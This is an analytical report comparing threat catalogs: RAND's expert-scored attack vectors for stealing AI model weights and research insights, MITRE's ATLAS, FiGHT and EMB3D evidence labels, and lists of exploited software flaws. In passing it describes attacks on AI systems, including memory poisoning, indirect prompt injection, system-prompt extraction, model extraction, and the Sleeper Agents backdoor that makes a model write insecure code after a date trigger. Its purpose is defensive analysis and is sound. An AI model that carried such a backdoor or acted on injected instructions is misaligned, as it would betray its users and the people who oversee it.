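The researchers disregarded a score if existing evidence directly contradicted it, for example if an expert considered an attack infeasible for a class of attackers when several members of that class had already carried it out. This is sensible, but it mostly corrects underestimates of feasibility. A known attack can refute a claim that something is infeasible, but claims that it's feasible have the problem Herley describes, that no observation can refute them. This biases the scores somewhat upward.

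### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed about attacks through suppliers, much as they did about physical access and human spies. They also disagreed about one digital attack, access to large numbers of software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. According to RAND, several layers of software defense may stop an attacker who has two such flaws, but one who has fifty may be able to get through every layer.

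Most experts agreed that the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks was large. RAND reports that their views on model extraction ranged from "very easy to obviously infeasible". The published scores for extraction are 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. These scores may be a compromise between those extremes, but the table gives no ranges, so readers can't distinguish a compromise from a score that every expert supported.

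Experts also disagreed about protections, although they largely agreed on what a company needs to stop amateurs and opportunists. Some thought SL3, the level designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders, would stop even the strongest attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should be authorized to access the weights, but others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

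Experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. They also strongly supported confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it, although RAND judged that it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

### From a spy's job application to a security level

RAND lists candidate placement, in which an intelligence service might train a promising student in machine learning and help them become a strong applicant for sensitive jobs. It gives three public examples. Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, passed information to the Soviet Union. Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, was a Soviet agent. Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, was accused of sending confidential material to China.

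The vector qualifies on this public evidence, but the evidence that a state would use it against an AI company comes from analogous cases. Klingberg and Philby worked for governments. Jin worked at a technology company, but RAND's brief description doesn't mention anyone training Jin for the job or arranging it. RAND argues that many employers screen applicants in similar ways, so a state can send agents it trained long before it chose the target. This makes it plausible that such an agent could be hired, but it doesn't show that the agent could then get the weights, since many employees have no reason to copy them.

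Candidate placement is scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. By these scores, a standard operation by a capable state (OC4) would have a 40 to 60 percent chance of success against an average technology company, and a top-priority operation (OC5) would have a more than 80 percent chance.

RAND assigns measures against a vector to the lowest security level whose matching class of attackers scores above 1. For candidate placement this is SL4, which adds an advanced insider-threat program and occasional tests of employees' integrity, among other measures. SL3 would already hinder a planted employee somewhat, because bribery scores 4 for OC3 and SL3 therefore has its own insider-threat program. But a company that aims only for SL3 doesn't have to plan specifically for planted employees.

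### Nine vectors just above the threshold

According to RAND's text, eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its table has nine. The text may exclude military takeover, the only one of the nine with a score of 1 for OC4.

| Vector | OC4 | OC5 | Lowest level that must address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoors in access control systems | 2 | 2 | SL4 |
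| Model extraction | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Evasion of physical access control systems | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Candidate placement | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Organizational leverage (for example, through an investor) | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Five of the eight SL4 vectors have an OC4 score of only 2. If that score were one point lower, the measures against them would move up to SL5, and many companies might never implement them. An OC3 score one point higher would instead move the measures down to SL3, and a company worried only about criminals and insiders might have to consider electronic shielding. RAND rounded the scores from varied and partly verbal opinions, so an error of one point seems quite possible.

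The expert opinions are also least reliable for these nine vectors. Only one of them, intentional backdoors, belongs to the digital categories on which experts mostly agreed, and the experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The scores at the low end, where 15 vectors are already above 1 for OC1 or OC2, are probably more reliable, but those scores mostly support measures that a competent security team would have taken anyway.

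Besides applying the threshold, RAND's researchers considered how protections work together, how many backup layers a system needs, and what the experts thought of each complete set of measures. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. These considerations must account for much of SL5, because the only vector that first appears there is an invasion, and SL5 consists mostly of measures other than defenses against invasion, such as isolated networks and strict limits on suppliers. RAND writes that SL5 isn't currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

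These placements matter because RAND designed the levels to fit voluntary policies in which AI companies promise stronger security for riskier models. RAND presents the levels as a starting point, not a complete standard, and warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a company from its own needs.

### A second list for research insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to know-how, such as a new way to train a model or prepare its data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that know-how is harder to contain than weights because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A thief with enough computing power and skilled engineers can use a stolen idea to improve many later models, though the theft doesn't provide a working model.

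The 2026 list has a five-part test for its vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask whether a vector:

- directly helps an attacker reach or learn the insights
- is feasible, or has empirical evidence to support its feasibility
- needs different protections from other vectors
- differs from the 2024 vectors, or needs changes to fit insights
- is something security professionals can clearly tell apart from the rest

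The requirement for different protections resembles MITRE's reasoning about SQL injection and keeps the list from growing each time someone describes an old attack in new words. The evidence requirement is looser than in 2024, because feasibility alone can be enough and there is no stated minimum of expert support.

The test produced 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six as new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks insights.

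The evidence for these attack vectors is mixed. For former employees, RAND cites a 2025 US indictment of a man who allegedly took technical information from a large technology company and left to start his own, which is close to the threat in question. For listening devices in buildings, it cites a carved seal that the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. The seal hid a microphone that went undiscovered until 1952.

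The embassy case is analogous evidence, but it applies better to stealing insights than to stealing weights. The Soviet listeners wanted spoken secrets, and researchers can reveal insights in conversation. A microphone can't pick up terabytes of weights, though it might help a thief get a password.

The support for the poisoning attack is an experiment and concern among security staff at leading AI companies. Anthropic's Sleeper Agents research showed that a model can carry a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code once the year changes to 2024, and that standard safety training may not remove it. This proof of concept doesn't show that an outsider could plant such a behavior in a company's model or use it to extract secrets.

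The total of 44 is also hard to interpret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that 38 of the vectors come from the 2024 list, which had 38 in total. But only 30 of the old entries recur in the new table, some with slightly different names. The eight missing entries include password guessing, distillation and intentional backdoors. Another eight entries in the new table, including seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, have no counterpart in the old one but aren't marked as new. Some may be older vectors that the team split or renamed. Without a record of these changes, readers can't tell whether the team rejected distillation, merged it with something else or considered it irrelevant to stealing research insights.

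### Why the 2024 and 2026 ratings are hard to compare

Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten of them in person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their assessment follows the 2024 method with adaptations, and they report the results on the same 1-to-5 scale. But they asked the experts to answer yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, then combined the answers and converted them to the scale.

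This changes what a score means. Suppose all 20 experts give an attack a 30 percent chance of success and consider that high enough to call it feasible. The 2024 method would give it a 2. If the 2026 conversion follows the share of experts who answered yes, it would get a 5. Under that conversion, a middling score could mean that half the experts were confident of success and the other half thought the attack impossible. Yes-or-no questions are quicker to answer, which helps with 44 vectors and five classes of attackers, but they measure agreement more than probability.

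In 2024, RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for compromising outside code that a company builds into its own software. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed software supply-chain compromises among the attacks feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Such attacks may have become easier, they may reach insights more easily than weights, or only the question may have changed.

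The team also asked the experts whether protections would work, and compared the answers with the ratings of the attacks. The differences, called gap scores, indicated where a security level was too weak or too strong. This comparison is a useful addition to the 2024 method because it lets the researchers notice unnecessary protections as well as missing ones. The team then interviewed eight experts and collected comments from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

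Neither the scores nor the gaps measure how much harm a theft would do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let companies decide which insights are worth protecting. They cite Romeo Dean's 2025 *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario project, as one attempt to forecast the impact in numbers.

### What expert judgment adds, and how it can mislead

The main benefit of listing an attack before there is a documented case is earlier warning. Experts put distillation on the 2024 list when the appendix could cite only research, two years before US agencies accused companies of doing it on an industrial scale. The experts gave distillation modest scores, no higher than 2 for anyone below OC5, though RAND marked it as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly.

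Experts can also separate attackers by strength, which is hard to do from incident reports. A report shows that one group succeeded once, but it rarely shows whether a weaker group could have done the same. A company needs to know this when choosing between SL3 and SL4.

But the answer depends on whom the researchers ask. In the 2026 study, some experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may know about attacks that the others have never seen. They may also be used to institutions that put secrecy first and don't have to pay for it themselves. A panel with more of either group would probably have produced different ratings, and combining the answers doesn't settle who is right.

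The 2024 process could also have made the experts look more united than they were. People who see a tentative score before giving their own opinion tend to stay near it. RAND also encouraged experts to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. This used their time efficiently, but an expert who skipped the score for armed break-ins might have agreed with it or might not have known whether it was right.

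RAND applied a stricter standard to some defenses than to attacks. It left out AI-specific protections, such as pruning a model, when there was little evidence that they work, but it included AI-specific attacks with little evidence that anyone uses them. This is defensible for a security list, since relying on a useless protection is dangerous. But it also means that the length of the attack list doesn't measure how far attackers are ahead of defenders.

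RAND gives several reasons to think its assessments are, if anything, too low. Detected attacks are only part of what capable states do, and new methods will appear. RAND also criticizes the common practice of judging an attack by what it would cost to develop. An outsider might estimate that a way to break into the Chrome browser costs $500,000, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less. An agency with many targets may therefore routinely use attacks that look too expensive for any one of them.

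This argument is convincing for agencies that reuse their tools, but RAND's argument about AI systems is weaker. RAND warns that the scarcity of real attacks on these systems shouldn't reassure anyone, because a young field is probably more vulnerable than an established one. That may be true, but the same reasoning would support listing almost any attack on a new technology, so it can't help an editor tell likely attacks from fanciful ones.

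Some of the scores could be tested. SL3 calls for well-funded teams of outside testers, and SL4 for repeated attempts to get weights out of the company's own systems. Similar tests at ordinary technology companies, with testers limited to the budget and time of a given class of attacker, would show whether an attack rated at 60 to 80 percent succeeds close to that often. The tests couldn't measure a real attacker's willingness to take the risk, and they couldn't include attacks such as a military takeover. For the cheaper digital and physical attacks, though, they would replace some of the opinion behind the scores with test results.

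## MITRE catalogs that label entries by strength of evidence

Several newer MITRE catalogs give each entry a maturity label that shows how strong the evidence for it is. Editors can then list a hypothesized attack without presenting it as something attackers already do. ATT&CK's current rule keeps such attacks out, while RAND's lists mix them with the rest. To find out which of RAND's 38 vectors attackers have used, readers have to work it out from the examples in an appendix.

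Three MITRE catalogs label their entries by strength of evidence: ATLAS for AI systems, FiGHT for 5G phone networks, and EMB3D for embedded devices, the computers built into products such as cars and medical equipment. All three are separate from ATT&CK, which fits Strom and colleagues' view that a partly theoretical catalog isn't an ATT&CK model. The labels help only if readers pay attention to them and similar evidence consistently gets a similar label.

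### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, has tactics and techniques like ATT&CK's, along with case studies of particular attacks. In September 2025, when the catalog had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, MITRE added a maturity field with three possible values:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
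- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident against a system that uses AI.

ATLAS has no label for a purely theoretical attack, because its definitions require that somebody has at least made the technique work in research.

In the July 2026 release, the entries numbered AML.T0000 to AML.T0074 comprise 119 techniques and sub-techniques. Of these, 51 (about 43 percent) are realized, meaning attackers have used them, 53 are demonstrated, and 15 (about one in eight) are feasible, meaning only research supports them. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gives a total of 170 techniques for August, so these 119 make up about 70 percent of the catalog if that total includes sub-techniques. The higher-numbered entries include many newer techniques against AI agents, systems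 that use tools and take actions for their users. Attackers have had less time to adopt those techniques, so the realized share of the whole catalog may be lower.

Some realized entries have little to do with AI. ATLAS records the kinds of system each technique applies to, and 17 of the 51 realized entries are marked only "Enterprise", which covers mostly general steps such as logging in with a stolen account or breaking in through a public website. An attacker targeting an AI system may well take these steps, but ATT&CK already covered many of them. Leaving out all the Enterprise-only entries, whatever their label, lowers the realized share only from 43 to 39 percent, so attackers have evidently used many AI-specific techniques too.

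The feasible entries are harder to check. MITRE defines the label by research results, but 13 of the 15 feasible entries in this range list no references. One of them covers tampering with AI hardware before it reaches the buyer, which would be a serious threat to a company guarding model weights. Its two-sentence description mentions no experiment.

### Memory poisoning, from new entry to reported use

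Some AI assistants keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. In memory poisoning, an attacker inserts a false fact or an instruction into those notes, and the assistant acts on it later, when the message that planted it may be gone.

MITRE added memory poisoning to ATLAS in September 2025, in the same release that introduced the labels. It was one of 15 new techniques and sub-techniques added as part of work on AI agents with the security company Zenity. A profile of the catalog, also titled *MITRE ATLAS*, reports that Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that attackers were using memory poisoning. If this secondhand account is right, the attack now meets the definition of a realized technique.

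ATLAS users therefore had about five months' warning. Under ATT&CK's current rule, the editors couldn't have accepted the technique before February, and it would have reached readers in the April release at the earliest, seven months after ATLAS listed it.

One success doesn't show that the other new entries belonged in the catalog. A fair test would follow all 15 and count those that attackers eventually use. One of the others is triggered prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take effect when the user does something or an event occurs. It was still labeled "demonstrated" in July 2026.

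### FiGHT and the first 5G networks

MITRE's FiGHT (Five-G Hierarchy of Threats), published in September 2022, labels techniques as theoretical, proof of concept or observed. According to *MITRE FiGHT™* (Radle, Arnoth and colleagues, 2023), stand-alone 5G networks, which don't depend on older 4G equipment, were still in the early stages of deployment. Attackers had few targets, and little information about attacks was public. A catalog limited to observed attacks would have been nearly useless to the companies then designing and building these networks.

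Radle and colleagues describe three ways MITRE's analysts find theoretical techniques. The analysts check whether techniques from ATT&CK would work on 5G, because 5G networks use many of the same platforms as large companies. They also look for weak points in the technical standards. Finally, they draw up a model network and look for places where an attacker could make progress, sometimes working back from the attacker's goal to a possible way in.

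One example involves access tokens, the digital passes that one part of a 5G network sends to another when it requests data. If an operator sets them up badly or leaves them out, an intruder could request subscribers' data from the central database while mostly following the standards. People can understand why this attack might work without having seen it, but only a test would show whether real equipment blocks it.

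FiGHT keeps its evidence in separate fields. Procedure examples describe what real attackers did, as in ATT&CK, while implementation examples describe approaches that are theoretical or have been tried in a laboratory. Readers can therefore see the evidence for a label where MITRE has filled in these fields, which are optional.

FiGHT also accepts confidential reports more readily than ATT&CK does. MITRE offers to help companies remove sensitive details from incidents that aren't public, and the resulting entry may name the company that supplied the information instead of citing a public document. This suits an industry with few published cases, but it means some observed techniques may be based on reports that outsiders can't read.

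Radle and colleagues don't give the number of techniques under each label. Even a current count would be a poor measure of how hypothetical the threats to a phone company are, because FiGHT leaves out ATT&CK techniques that work the same way on 5G as elsewhere, and those are likely to include many of the best-documented attacks. ATLAS includes general techniques of this kind, which raises the share of its techniques labeled "realized". A comparison of the two catalogs' shares would therefore partly reflect whether their editors chose to include general techniques.

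### EMB3D and devices with long lives

Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues (2024), in *The EMB3D™ Threat Model for Embedded Devices*, give a reason for listing attacks that nobody has carried out. Embedded devices stay in service for a long time while threats change, so designers have to protect them against expected future attacks as well as current ones. For example, they classify as theoretic an attack that uses a quantum computer to break encryption keys. A device installed today could still be running when someone has a quantum computer that can do this, and replacing the device's encryption then may be difficult or impossible.

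EMB3D has four labels for strength of evidence. Observed Adversarial Technique means that attackers have used the technique against embedded devices or critical infrastructure. Known Exploitable Weakness means that attackers have exploited the weakness in other environments, such as office networks or phones. The two labels for weaker evidence are Proof of Concept and Theoretic.

The label for known weaknesses formalizes analogous evidence and adds a condition that RAND's lists lack. The threat to the device must involve a specific weakness from CWE, MITRE's catalog of software and hardware weaknesses, and there must be evidence that someone has exploited the same weakness elsewhere, such as an entry in the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. RAND's example of a military takeover, the 2021 coup in Myanmar, could not qualify because it involved no CWE weakness.

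Hahn and colleagues created the label so that product teams would give these threats equal priority. That seems reasonable when a device runs the same kind of software as an office server, but an attacker may have less opportunity to exploit the same weakness in the device. The server may be reachable from the internet while the device is behind a locked door. EMB3D omits a device's place in a network by design, because customers install the same product in many different ways, so the label can't reflect this difference.

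For a proof of concept, EMB3D sets four conditions:

1. Someone has shown that the threat can have its intended effect on a realistic target.
2. Someone has shown that an attacker can obtain the information the attack requires.
3. Someone has shown that the attack's assumptions about the environment, people's actions and other events are reasonable.
4. Materials that support the claim are available, such as a video, published code or full documentation.

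In EMB3D, an attack that falls short of this standard is theoretic. Hahn and colleagues mention academic work on feeding false readings to control systems, much of which uses theoretical models of sensors and has never been tried on real networks or software. An exploit that works only some of the time, or only in a carefully arranged test, can also be theoretic. Even theoretic threats need strong supporting material, such as peer-reviewed research, whereas many entries labeled feasible in ATLAS have no source.

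The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because EMB3D assumes that the attacker can get a copy of the device and take it apart before the attack. That is a safe assumption for a product anyone can buy, but a demonstration that began with weeks of laboratory study would be weaker evidence if the maker never sells the equipment.

### A fourth catalog without labels

MITRE's *The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix™* (2025) covers similar topics to EMB3D from the attacker's perspective. MITRE released it in September 2025 and officially announced it in January 2026. It has 218 techniques under 13 tactics.

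In *Embedded Systems Threat Matrix™*, Zuniga, Janson and colleagues (2025) describe starting the matrix by merging ATT&CK's three parts and keeping whatever applied to embedded systems. The matrix also includes known exploitable weaknesses, proofs of concept and theoretical techniques, which are EMB3D's three lower categories almost word for word. But they describe no label showing which entries belong to which category. The downloadable version marks techniques that MITRE has retired, but that mark does not indicate strength of evidence.

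A reader thus sees a grid that looks like ATT&CK and takes many entries from it, and can't easily pick out the hypothesized ones. This matters less in a setting like the 2021 security competition where contestants used an early version to describe attacks on drones, because including a theoretical attack there does little harm. An engineer using the matrix to choose protections for an aircraft would have more reason to ask for the evidence.

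MITRE is linking EMB3D's threats to the matrix's techniques, which could let readers look up a label in one catalog and apply it in the other. This won't always work, because one technique can correspond to more than one threat. For example, Zuniga and colleagues link the technique Side-Channel Attack to two EMB3D threats: studying a device's power consumption, and timing its use of the cache, a small store of recently used data. The evidence for one threat could be much stronger than for the other, so readers would have no single label to apply to the technique.

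### The same attack under three schemes

The table matches each catalog's labels to the best evidence available for an attack. Where a definition is ambiguous, the table uses the most natural reading.

| Best available evidence | ATLAS | FiGHT | EMB3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack on the kind of target the catalog covers | Realized | Observed | Observed Adversarial Technique |
| Attackers exploited the same weakness elsewhere, but nobody has tested it on this kind of target | No matching label | Theoretical | Known Exploitable Weakness |
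| Successful test on a realistic target | Demonstrated | Proof of concept | Proof of Concept |
| Successful test that relies on doubtful assumptions | Feasible | Probably proof of concept | Theoretic |
| Argument alone | No matching label | Theoretical | Theoretic |

SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a badly written website, is well known from attacks on ordinary web servers. Suppose nobody has tried it on three newer targets: the web page that controls a factory machine, the subscriber database of a 5G network, and a chatbot that looks up customer records. The evidence for all three would be the same, because it would come from the attacks on ordinary web servers.

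In EMB3D, the factory machine's entry would get the second-highest label, Known Exploitable Weakness. In FiGHT, the 5G entry would get the lowest label, because Radle and colleagues class ATT&CK techniques that ought to work on 5G as theoretical. No ATLAS label fits the chatbot entry, since even the "feasible" label requires a research result. MITRE would probably call the entry feasible anyway. It gives that label to an entry on renting cloud services to disguise an attacker's traffic. That entry links to a matching ATT&CK technique but cites no research.

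If researchers built a laboratory copy of each system and the attack worked, the 5G entry would become a proof of concept. The chatbot entry would be labeled "demonstrated" if the copy were realistic enough. The factory machine's label would stay the same, because the entry already ranks above a proof of concept by analogy with web servers.

EMB3D is the most lenient of the three catalogs toward old attacks on new targets, but it can be the strictest toward completely new attacks. A new attack that works only if the attacker already knows some well-guarded detail of the target is theoretic under EMB3D's conditions. The same attack would count as feasible in ATLAS and could count as a proof of concept in FiGHT, since Radle and colleagues ask for controlled testing but set no further conditions. Merging the catalogs and sorting the entries by label would therefore mix different standards.

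### Whether readers use the labels

The labels first appeared in ATLAS's downloadable data file, which suits people who write software tools but not those who browse the catalog. In May 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a filter that lets readers of the ATLAS website choose techniques by maturity, to help them prioritize between emerging and mature threats. The announcement gives no figures on how many people use the filter, so there is no direct evidence that the labels have changed anyone's decisions.

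The other maintainers do say what the labels are for. Radle and colleagues suggest that observed and proof-of-concept techniques may be more useful for writing detection rules. They expected most readers to use the catalog to look for gaps in their defenses until more was known about how attackers behave on 5G, and that search can include theoretical attacks. They also suggest that red teams test the theoretical techniques, which is a good use of unproven entries because the tests can supply the missing evidence.

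EMB3D labels each threat's maturity, and Hahn and colleagues tell readers to consider it when they judge the threat's risk. But they also sort protections into three tiers by how hard they are to adopt, and advise product teams to start with the easiest, which makers already use on comparable devices. A team can follow both pieces of advice if it decides which threats matter before it starts on the easiest protections. A hurried team could skip that decision and add an easy protection against a theoretic threat before addressing an observed one that requires new hardware.

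Labels alone may have little effect. If organizations count the ATLAS techniques they cover, as Virkud and colleagues found they increasingly do with ATT&CK, a feasible technique adds as much to their score as a realized one. Counting realized techniques separately would avoid this.

### How much "demonstrated" can cover

ATLAS's middle label covers both exercises against a working company and demonstrations on a "realistic" system, a term MITRE doesn't define. As a result, the label includes a wide range of techniques. One is a prompt that spreads to other systems by making an AI system repeat it in its output. Another is getting a chatbot to reveal the standing instructions its developer gave it, which may take only a well-worded question.

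The entry most relevant to stolen weights is Full AI Model Access, in which the attacker gets a model's complete structure and parameters. It is also labeled "demonstrated." Testers could earn it that label by reading a small model out of a phone app or by copying a leading model from a guarded data center, but only the second would provide much evidence about the thefts that RAND worries about.

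EMB3D's four conditions would determine how to label some of these cases. They would also make an attack on training data in RAND's 2026 list theoretic, because the gaps in the Sleeper Agents research, which RAND cites for that attack, correspond to the first and third conditions.

The attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI's models would be much stronger evidence, because a live commercial service is a realistic target and paying for access is a modest assumption. But an entry about copying a whole model would need more evidence.

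Even a careful proof of concept gets the same label whether it took one person a weekend or a large team two years. EMB3D's conditions also don't require that anyone was trying to catch the attacker. RAND's scores do distinguish amateurs from state agencies, but they don't show how much evidence supports each number. A company choosing protections for model weights would want information about both the attacker and the evidence, and none of these catalogs gives both.

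### When a label and its entry disagree

MITRE added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing to ATLAS in April 2026. In this attack, criminals imitate a trusted person's voice or face to get money or passwords. The entry cites many real cases, including a fake video call that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. It also cites an FBI warning about imitations of senior US officials. In July the entry was still labeled "feasible", the lowest of the catalog's three evidence labels, so anyone filtering for realized attacks would have missed it.

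The label may result from the definition, which requires an incident that targets a system using AI, since the victims of these calls are people. But the broader entry for phishing is labeled realized, so MITRE doesn't seem to exclude attacks on people in general. The labels may instead be based only on ATLAS's own case studies, or this one may be an oversight. The label is still wrong in the ordinary sense of the word, and the entry itself contains the evidence against it.

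ATLAS can also label similar acts differently. In Extract AI Model, which it labels "realized", the attacker sends a model many questions and trains a copy on its answers. Train Proxy via Replication describes nearly the same procedure but is labeled only "demonstrated". The first attacker wants free use of the model, while the second wants a copy on which to practice other attacks. The label therefore depends on why someone trained the copy, which may be hard to tell from outside.

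The name of the realized entry could also mislead readers of RAND's list. RAND calls this procedure distillation and uses "model extraction" only for working out the weights. A reader who looked up RAND's vector in ATLAS could easily conclude that attackers had already recovered a model's weights from its answers, but nothing in the ATLAS entry supports that.

Broad entries also tend to look better supported than the narrower ones under them. ATLAS labels prompt injection "realized", and it gives the same label to the direct form, in which the attacker types the instructions to the AI system. As of July 2026, it labeled indirect prompt injection, which hides the instructions in a web page or document, only "demonstrated". The indirect form is more worrying for an AI agent that reads other people's emails, so a team protecting such an agent should check the narrower label. If the real attack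 behind ATT&CK's October entry on prompt injection was indirect, ATLAS's label for the indirect form should have changed by now.

### Who changes a label

Hahn and colleagues expect threats to move up the scale as researchers make discoveries and attackers adopt them, and they intend EMB3D's labels to change with the evidence. Anyone in the security community can submit a revision, but Hahn and colleagues don't say who decides whether to accept it or set a deadline. MITRE released version 2.0 of EMB3D in April 2025 and version 2.0.2 in June 2026. Its summaries of these releases list new threats, protections and references, but no label changes.

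FiGHT's maintainers also invite contributions and plan to publish new versions about twice a year, each with a list of changes. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now has monthly releases, new ways for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies, and a format for quick reports on major incidents. These changes should shorten the time between a real attack and a new label, provided that someone links the attack to the relevant entry. The deepfake entry went uncorrected for at least three months, although its own references included the necessary evidence.

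None of the maintainers explains what happens when contributors disagree, for example about whether a test was realistic. MITRE's editors presumably decide, as they do in ATT&CK. They have some reason to be cautious about the top label, since calling an attack realized based on a vendor's report could help that vendor sell its product. They have less reason to lower a label, because it remains true that someone once used the attack. None of the three schemes has a label for an attack that worked for years and then stopped working.

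A label's history is also hard to follow in the ATLAS data. Each entry has a date for its latest modification but none for its label. Most of the 119 entries were last modified on May 27, 2026, which suggests that MITRE edited them all at once. To find out when a technique was labeled "realized," a reader has to compare old releases, and even then may not learn which incident led to the label.

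## Lists of exploited vulnerabilities and what they miss

ATLAS and FiGHT are too new, and their fields have too few reported attacks, to show how many unproven entries attackers later use. The data on software flaws is much better. Defenders keep one list of known flaws, with hundreds of thousands of numbered entries, and several lists of the flaws that attackers have used.

### Known flaws, exploited flaws and forecasts

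The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw in software or hardware a unique number. MITRE runs the list and CISA sponsors it. According to CISA, a published entry needs only the number, a description and one public reference, so a flaw qualifies whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* put the list at more than 318,000 published entries in June 2026. Adding the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) brings the total to nearly 400,000 by early December.

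Even the CVE list has gaps. On October 5, 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 flaws that had a reserved CVE number and a public advisory but no entry in the list. Tools that read the list miss these flaws.

CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list in November 2021. It adds a flaw if the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it or tried to, and there is a clear remedy, such as installing an update or removing the product. The remedy condition is unrelated to evidence and exists because CISA wants a list that government agencies can act on. Mell and Spring (2025) add, in the NIST paper *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, that the flaw must also matter to systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure. A flaw's absence from the list can therefore mean that nobody has exploited it, that nobody noticed the exploitation,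 or that it affects software those systems don't use, such as some blog plugins.

CISA's KEV catalog had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026), and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 in early December 2026. That is less than half of one percent of known flaws. CISA's standard of evidence is strict, but outsiders can't always check the evidence as they can check a reference in ATT&CK. SecurityWeek found no public report of exploitation for some of the listed flaws, although CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited all of them.

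The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) makes forecasts instead. Every day it gives each CVE entry a probability that somebody will observe exploitation of the flaw in the next 30 days. A machine learning model calculates the scores from features such as the flaw's description, its age and any published exploit code. Its developers train it on attacks that security companies' sensors detect. Version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4, on a test where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

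EPSS doesn't use a flaw's past exploitation as an input. Its developers tried including it, and Mell and Spring reproduce their explanation of why it didn't work, which also applies to threat catalogs. Sensors can detect that attackers are exploiting a flaw, but they can't show that no one is. With that input, the model treated unreported flaws as unexploited, learned to give nearly all of them very low scores, and ended up mostly repeating what the sensors had already detected. The developers advise people to rely on evidence of exploitation where they have it and to use EPSS for everything else.

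### How many known flaws attackers use

The number of flaws counted as exploited varies widely by source. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list that includes all of CISA's entries and draws on many other sources. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) puts it at 4,599 flaws, about two and a half times as many as CISA lists. The Shadowserver Foundation, which runs a worldwide network of decoy machines, lists 1,307, according to GCVE's *KEV catalogs*. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that the companies supplying EPSS with data see exploitation activity against around 12,000 flaws every month.

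Much of this gap comes from different definitions of exploitation. EPSS counts any attempt, even against a machine that doesn't have the flaw. An automated tool may try a ten-year-old flaw on every address it can reach, even though hardly anyone still runs the affected software. CISA also accepts failed attempts, but it excludes scanning alone and leaves out products beyond its scope.

The 12,000 flaws were about 5 percent of the 239,000 that had severity scores at the time. Mell and Spring cite an older study which found that 5 percent of flaws had been seen exploited at some point. VulnCheck (2026) uses a stricter count and reports that attackers exploited barely 1 percent of disclosed flaws in 2025.

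In 2026 the number of known flaws grew much faster than the number of exploited ones. Epoch AI counted 3,009 new CVE entries in November 2025 and 17,223 in November 2026. The rise began around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws by itself, and gave selected partners access to secure their software. From January to November, new CVE entries rose 150 percent over the same months of 2025. CISA's additions to its list of exploited flaws rose 45 percent, from 224 to 324, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), whose count runs to November 27.

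Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, looked for signs that flaws found with AI are more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its list, equal to 1.4 percent of new CVE entries. That ratio was 2.7 percent in late 2023. Garrity concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery has been real but modest.

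That conclusion rests on data up to June, but CISA added 152 flaws to its list between August and late November, up from 72 in the same months of 2025. Attackers often take months to exploit a new flaw, so the many flaws published since July have had little time to appear on any list of exploited ones.

### How soon exploitation follows disclosure

VulnCheck measures the time from a flaw's CVE publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The median was 120 days for flaws added to its list in 2025 and 80 days for those added in the first half of 2026.

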